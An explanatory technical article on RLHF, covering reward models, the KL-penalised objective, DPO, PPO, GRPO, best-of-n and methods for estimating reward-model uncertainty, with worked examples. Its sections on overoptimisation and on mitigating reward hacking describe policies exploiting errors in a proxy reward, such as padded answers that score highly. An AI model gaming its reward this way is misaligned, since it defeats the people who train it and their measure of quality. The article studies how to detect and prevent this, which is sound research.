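# When a reward model and its reference policy disagree: uncertainty and out-of-distribution error in RLHF

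## How reward models and reference policies work together in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model, which can already write fluent text, then trains to produce answers that score well. The usual training objective also penalises it for diverging from the model it started as, which is called the reference policy (or the base policy in some papers). OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, made the method famous.

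The reward model can make errors because it learned from a limited number of comparisons and has to score kinds of text that nobody compared. One proposal for finding these errors is to look for answers on which the reward model and the reference policy disagree. To judge that proposal, we need to know how RLHF combines the two models.

### Responses as draws from a distribution

A user supplies a prompt, $x$, and the language model returns a response, $y$. The model writes the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text that the model uses to predict the next token. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with the prompt "The color of the sky", to which the model adds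 "is" and then "blue".

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model one can take the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, so that the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a probability distribution over all possible responses to $x$. Nobody could write that distribution out in full. Its value for any one response is easy to compute, though, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the product as below, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

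$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}).$$

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5. The two-token response has probability 0.4, and its log-probability is −0.22 − 0.69, or about −0.92.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so it can only fall as the response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.5, a 200-token response has a log-probability of about −139 and a 400-token response about −277, although the model is equally sure of each token. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of similar size, in which a response at −261.5 counts as high-probability and one at −462 as low-probability. Even the "high" one has an ordinary probability below $10^{-113}$,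 so "probable" here only makes sense in comparison with other responses.

A high log-probability under the reference policy does not mean that a response is good. A reference policy has usually been pre-trained on a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) and then trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Both stages teach it what text is likely to come next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

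### From pairwise choices to a score

RLHF needs a further signal to choose among the responses a model might plausibly write, and it gets that signal from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, particularly when tone or harmlessness matters and no single answer is correct. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

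To get from such records to scores, RLHF borrows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

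Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices, but only as noise around one shared scale. It fits poorly when people choose differently because they value different things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly describes the learned reward as a lossy compression of varied, context-dependent values into one number.

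The reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the comparison records, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, engineers often initialise the reward model from the same fine-tuned model that serves as the reference policy. The two models then share everything learned before training on the comparisons, including any gaps in that learning.

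The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, and adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data just as well. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. A trained network still outputs definite numbers, but the comparisons used to train it don't determine their zero point. Scores of 3.5 and 1.0 for two responses to the same prompt predict that people will prefer the first 92% of the time, but the same scores for an answer about cooking and an answer about tax law don't indicate which answer is better.

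Researchers who want to plot several reward models together have to choose a zero point for each one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's rewards so that the starting policy had an average reward of 0. This adds the same constant to a model's rewards on every prompt, so the offsets between prompts don't change.

### The training objective and its optimum

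With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to get the highest expected reward. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

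Rafailov and colleagues argue that without the penalty, a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers or drift away from the responses on which the reward model is accurate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes the penalty as a regulariser, or a prior, that guards against an imperfect reward model. The argument about drift uses closeness to the reference policy as a rough sign that responses resemble the reward model's training data. This is most plausible when the responses people compared came from the reference policy. The connection is weaker when teams reuse public comparison data with answers from other models.

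The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy obtained by multiplying each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi=\pi^*$, which makes the divergence zero.

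In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.45. That probability rises to 0.86 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.997 at $\beta=0.25$, where the reference policy's preference for A has little effect.

In logarithms, $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$. The reference log-probability and the scaled reward add, so a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other. A response that is 20 nats less likely than another under the reference policy is equally likely under $\pi^*$ if its reward is $20\beta$ higher, which is only 2 units when $\beta=0.1$.

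The same equation also runs backwards:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, is the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$. In the example with $\beta=1$, B's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.45, so its implicit reward is 1.51, and A's fell from 0.90 to 0.55, so its implicit reward is −0.49. The difference is 2, as expected. Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this identity, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

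We can compute an implicit reward for any policy that has a reference policy. This reward matches the one used in training only to the extent that training reached the optimum. It measures how far the policy has moved from its reference, so it differs from the reference log-probability alone.

### Approaching the optimum in practice

Because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, engineers can't compute the optimal policy directly and must approximate it. Policy-gradient methods draw responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the parameters to make responses that score better than expected more probable. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an extra network called a critic estimates the expected score from each point in a response, and a clipping rule limits how far each update can move token probabilities from those of a recent version of the policy. The KL penalty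 instead compares the policy with the fixed reference policy. Implementations commonly include this penalty in the score, training on $r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores for that prompt. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with GRPO, mostly using rewards from programs that check answers in mathematics and code. These programs do not measure helpfulness or tone, so developers still need learned reward models for those.

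Best-of-$n$ sampling requires no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that this response scores higher than a single fresh draw, under the same reward model, with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 94% for $n=16$. The method's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, and in practice very nearly equal to that: about 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that for long responses, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-$n$ achieves the same reward as the KL-penalised optimum at the same divergence. This makes it convenient for experiments, since researchers can adjust the strength of optimisation by changing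 $n$. Every response it returns comes from the reference policy, though at large $n$ it may be one that the policy rarely produces.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

The derivations above hold for any reward function, but in practice a developer has only a proxy reward, the learned model's score, which stands in for what people want. Ideally, one would check the proxy against a gold reward, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. No laboratory has such a function, so experimenters use a substitute. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, so they could score any response with both the gold model and a proxy. *Rethinking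 Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also treats one reward model in a collection as gold and the others as its proxies. Because the gold reward in such work is correct only by stipulation, these experiments can show how a proxy departs from the model that supplied its labels, but they can't reveal errors that the two share.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ weights each response by the exponential of its proxy reward divided by $\beta$, so it exponentiates the proxy's errors too. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy makes that response $e^{5}$, or about 148, times more probable relative to correctly scored ones than it should be. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows more generally that the harm from a flawed proxy grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

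Early in training, the gold reward usually rises with the proxy reward, even though the proxy is flawed. Overoptimisation is training past the point where this holds, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Gao and colleagues, who measured the effect, connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

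A developer working with real people's preferences sees only the proxy score rise, and can measure the gold reward only by paying for more human judgements. Querying the reference policy takes little compute. It gives a log-probability for any response, and it was trained on far more text than any set of comparisons contains. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu and colleagues treat RLHF as a way of combining information from the reward model and the reference policy, and propose examining where the two conflict. Some conflict is necessary, because a reward model that always agreed with the reference policy would add little new information. The question is whether the reference policy can still help identify where the reward model is wrong.

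## What a reward model does not know, and how far it can tell

If a reward model could flag its own errors, developers would hardly need the reference policy to find them. Several research groups have tried to make this possible by attaching an uncertainty estimate to each score. These estimates cover only some of the ways a score can be wrong, so it helps to separate the causes of error before looking at the methods.

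### Where reward errors come from

One cause is a shortage of data. Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well but can give very different scores to a response unlike any in the set. Training returns one of these settings, and the model's output doesn't show that the others would have scored the response differently. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons of the right kind would reduce it.

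Annotators also differ from one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day. This variation creates aleatoric uncertainty. If people split evenly between two answers, the right prediction is 50%, and more labels will not change that. Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that the distinction between this and uncertainty that more labels can reduce matters when a developer decides which examples to send to annotators. A model's least confident predictions include many pairs on which people disagree, and labels for those pairs add little information.

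With several plausible settings of the parameters to hand, one can separate the two numerically. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability of that choice under parameters $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

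If two equally plausible settings both give a probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average prediction and total variance are still 0.5 and 0.25, but about 0.20 of the variance is epistemic. A single reward model's output of 0.5 would not distinguish the two cases.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, explains that the split depends on the assumed statistical model. The Bradley–Terry model puts all the randomness into the annotator's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself counts as epistemic. Some researchers let the reward vary randomly too, which pulls the predicted preferences towards 50%.

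Other errors remain however much data is collected, because the model can't express the true preferences. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No model that gives each answer a single reward can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%. More labels only bring its predictions closer to 50%.

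Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler's team blamed time pressure, saying that hurried annotators had favoured copied text as a quick guide to accuracy. More labels from the same hurried people would have strengthened the bias. A test on held-out labels wouldn't have revealed it, because those labels contain the same bias.

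Most uncertainty methods for reward models estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. If the labels are biased or the model can't represent the preferences, more data can shrink this estimate towards zero without reducing the error.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model's input can differ from the comparison data because a user asks something new or because the language model answers a familiar prompt in an unfamiliar way. During RLHF, the difference comes mainly from the responses, since the developer can keep the training prompts fixed but the policy's responses change with every update.

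LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one reward model from the OpenAssistant project under each kind of change. They used pairs of summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise, and machine-translated the English prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher score. They also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

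| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the source text lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Translating the summaries lowered it by more than six and also made the model's confidence less trustworthy.

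For a finer-grained test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. With small changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Larger changes lowered confidence too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text, though they concede that the human preference may no longer hold for such badly scrambled summaries. Slightly unfamiliar responses were therefore harder to catch than very unfamiliar ones. Scrambling the prompt had surprisingly little effect, even when the prompt became completely random, so this model seems to have judged summaries largely without regard to the text they summarised.

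Random changes to a response test a reward model less severely than optimisation does, because they aren't chosen to raise the score. RLHF moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the policy could arrive at text that is far from the comparison data but still outscores the alternatives by a large margin and with high confidence.

Reward models can also do well on unfamiliar text by favoring responses that are merely probable. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, created 69 distribution shifts and found that LLaMA reward models performed remarkably well on the most extreme ones. This was partly because the models typically preferred low-perplexity responses, meaning those whose tokens a language model rates as probable on average. That preference works as long as the better response is also the more probable one. The reward models often failed on examples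 crafted to probe for this weakness, including some that offered 100 dollars for an incorrect answer. A preference for probable text, which a reward model may inherit from its base model, would also make its scores agree with the reference policy for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Estimating uncertainty from the reward model alone

Detecting unfamiliar input takes the least compute when the method uses only the reward model's scores. LeVine and colleagues borrowed the energy score from image classification. For a pair of responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, and a higher value is supposed to indicate less familiar input. When one pair had translated summaries and the other had the originals, the translated pair received the higher energy score about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For translated prompts the figure was 63%. A basic weakness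 of the energy score in this setting is that it depends on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary.

Most researchers use an ensemble instead. They train several reward models with deliberate variation, then use the mean of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation $u$ as the uncertainty. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new randomly initialized final layer and separately reweighted the comparisons for each member, assigning each a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The members should agree where the data largely determine the score and disagree elsewhere.

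Full copies of a large model take a lot of compute and memory, so the members of many ensembles share most of their weights. One design keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains many small networks, called heads, on its last-layer embedding, the vector $z$ it computes for a prompt and response. Another gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies every layer of the shared model.

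The arbitrary zero point can also make the members of an ensemble seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one member scores two responses at 1 and 3, and another scores them at 6 and 8. Both predict an 88% chance that people prefer the second response, but the standard deviation of each response's scores is about 3.5, large enough to suggest serious disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls every member's rewards towards zero. Another term keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so that the heads don't all converge on the same solution.

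Dropout produces something like an ensemble from one model. It sets a random part of the embedding to zero, computes the reward, and repeats this with other random choices. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to a policy trained by DPO and uses the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference policy's log-probability is the same in every repetition, so it doesn't affect the spread of the rewards.

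A Bayesian linear head replaces the repeated sampling with a formula. It assumes that the reward is linear in the embedding, $r=\theta^\top z$, and starts from a Gaussian prior on the weights with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The comparison data then narrow the range of plausible weights. Near its peak, the posterior distribution is approximately Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top .$$

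Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and $w_i$ is larger for pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%. (*RewardUQ* sets all these weights to 1 to save computation.) The variance of a linear function $\theta^\top z$ is $z^\top H^{-1}z$, so the uncertainty about the reward is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, $\lambda=1$, and the data are 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Then $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response at $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.1 and one at $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, because all 99 comparisons give evidence about the value of the first feature and none give evidence about the second.

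The same example shows a problem with measuring uncertainty for a single response. Suppose the second coordinate encodes the topic of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt always share it, so it cancels in every comparison and $H$ never grows in that direction. The reward of every response on the topic then looks uncertain, even though the topic does not affect which response is better. For choosing between two responses, the relevant quantity is $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1}d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their embeddings.

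A closely related method measures distance from the training data in the embedding space. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define

$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\big(e_i^+e_i^{+\top}+e_i^-e_i^{-\top}\big),$$

where $e$ is the last-layer embedding. Unlike $H$, the matrix $M$ adds up the responses themselves and not their differences, so $U$ is small when a response points in a direction that many training responses share. The Mahalanobis distance, on which other researchers have based an outlier test for reward hacking, belongs to the same family. One can compute $M^{-1}$ in advance and apply it to any reward model that someone has already trained.

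Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the gap between the true and estimated reward is, with high probability, at most $U$ plus a constant. The term $U$ covers errors in the final layer's weights, and the constant covers all other errors. The bound is therefore of little help if the network misrepresents a response, for instance by giving a plausible but unsound argument nearly the same embedding as a sound one. The unsound argument would then be close to the training data, but its score would still be wrong.

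### How the methods compare

Until recently, most papers picked one of these methods and used it without comparing it with the others. *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compared four on equal terms: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other sets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They evaluated all the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The underlying language models were either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, the team ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

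In this comparison each method gives an interval around the reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ count all correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ count the confident ones among them. The researchers used $\alpha=0.2$. Take a model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right. If it is confident about everything, it scores 0.40. If it is confident about 50 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.46.

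The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size made more difference than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both use a fixed embedding, and they did much better when it came from a Skywork reward model. When it came from general-purpose Qwen 3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which also adjust the language model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have done better with a different starting model. The gains from larger models diminished with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

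The best way to improve an uncertainty estimate is to start from a model trained on 26 million more preference pairs. That training also improves the reward itself, so part of the advantage is higher plain accuracy. The ranking also depends on the chosen interval widths, which are two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of heads and half of one for the Bayesian head.

*RewardUQ* doesn't optimise any policy against the estimated rewards, so its comparison can't show which estimate would stay reliable in RLHF. The omission was deliberate, to separate the quality of the estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. RewardBench contains some difficult pairs, but none were included because optimising a policy had shown that they fool the reward model under test.

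### Ensembles that are wrong together

An ensemble detects errors only where its members make different ones. To see this, write the score of member $i$ as

$$R_i=r^*+c+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $c$ is an error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the member's own error, which averages out to zero. With many members, the mean score approaches $r^*+c$. The standard deviation reflects only the $\varepsilon_i$. If $c=2$ and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ensemble overrates the response by 2 points and gives an uncertainty of 0.3. Adding more members doesn't help.

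Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same labels and usually start from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving tested how much this matters, using language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and human comparisons of summaries. They first used the ensemble to select which comparisons to train on. When they selected 4,096 pairs, those on which the members disagreed most produced no better a reward model than pairs picked at random.

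That result alone doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates were bad, since all the pairs might have been about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on the full data and used it as an oracle to supply the labels for a new ensemble. They therefore knew the correct preference probability for every pair and could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs perfectly by error. Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

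Their reward models' preference probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. The two findings are compatible because calibration concerns averages over many predictions. A model that gives 70% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them are right, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model is the cause. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also keeps the ensemble members alike. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, but did not test this. Their models were also tiny by current standards, so the 0.36 is better read as a reason for caution about shared starting points than as an estimate for today's reward models.

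Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion, stated in their paper's title, that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write that Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles helped in both best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, but noted that the members can share failure modes.

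### Lowering the reward where uncertainty is high

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate can lower the reward of uncertain responses, a strategy known as pessimism. Coste and colleagues used ensembles to try three rules for how much to lower it: use the mean score, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from one formula.

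They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity $r$ with distribution $p$, which could come from an ensemble or a Bayesian head. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays a cost of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

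The solution uses the same rearrangement as the optimal policy in RLHF. Let $Q^*$ be proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its smallest value is zero, at $Q=Q^*$. Therefore

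$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $\exp\big(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)\big)$, and the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance rule, with the multiple fixed at $1/(2\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary makes smaller changes and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the lowest reward dominates the expectation and $\tilde r$ approaches that reward.

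Suppose that eight members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. The pessimistic reward is 1.32 at $\beta=10$, 0.43 at $\beta=1$ and −0.84 at $\beta=0.1$, close to the minimum of −1. The Gaussian formula is accurate at $\beta=10$ but gives −5.8 at $\beta=0.1$, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess pessimism but still recommend the Gaussian version as a default for small ensembles, because these have too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

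The derivation does not determine how pessimistic a developer should be. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the penalty on leaving the reference policy, which they say is for simplicity, since the two play different roles. They also show that Bayesian averaging over the unknown reward leads instead to $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which treats uncertainty as a bonus. The pessimism therefore comes from wanting to guard against reward hacking, not from the mathematics of uncertainty.

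The formula also cannot correct an error that the whole ensemble shares. In the earlier example, the members overrated a response by 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$ the Gaussian rule deducts 0.45, which leaves the response overrated by 1.55. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is only as good as the distribution it is computed from, and their paper is theoretical, with no training runs.

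### Two attempts to use uncertainty in training

Zhang and colleagues did train policies, so their experiments are better evidence that a reward model's uncertainty can be useful. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on its labels. They then ran PPO on dialogue and summarisation tasks and saved the policy's responses every ten steps. The embedding distance $U$ generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with roughly as many parameters in total as the proxy, tracked the gap less closely, especially in summarisation, and increasing the ensemble to five models didn't fix this. Since both $U$ and the gap tend to grow during training, part of their relationship may reflect how long the policy has trained rather than an ability to identify overrated responses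 at a given step.

The training method AdvPO considers every version of the reward model's final layer that remains plausible given the data, and uses the one that gives the policy the lowest average reward. It applies this same layer to all responses. Subtracting a penalty from each response's reward separately is harsher, because it allows a different worst case for every response. AdvPO also measures rewards relative to a set of acceptable answers, such as good responses written by annotators, so that pessimism doesn't prevent all improvement in the policy.

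For the final evaluation, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies using a mix of GPT-4 and human judgements. In summarisation, AdvPO's answers won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. In dialogue, they won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. A good part of the gain in summarisation came from the acceptable answers, because when PPO also had access to them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%. A simpler method, which subtracted a penalty based on $U$ from each response's reward, also beat PPO, by 50% to 30% in summarisation and 33.5% to 27% in dialogue.

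More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed UARM, a method designed for GRPO. Its motivating example has four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a padded, heavily formatted one scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so after GRPO standardises the scores, the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66. The update makes the good answer less likely because one unreliable score raised the mean.

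UARM's reward model predicts quantiles of the rating a response would receive and uses the median as the reward. Conformal prediction then adjusts the width of the prediction interval. It sets aside some rated examples and records how wide the interval would have to be to include each rating. With 999 such examples and a target of 90%, it uses the 900th smallest width as the threshold. The width needed for a new example from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when added to the other 999, so the interval includes the new rating at least 90% of the time. During GRPO, UARM gives less weight to responses with wide intervals.

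Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by checking how well the reward predicted the ratings on the half of each test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
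| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

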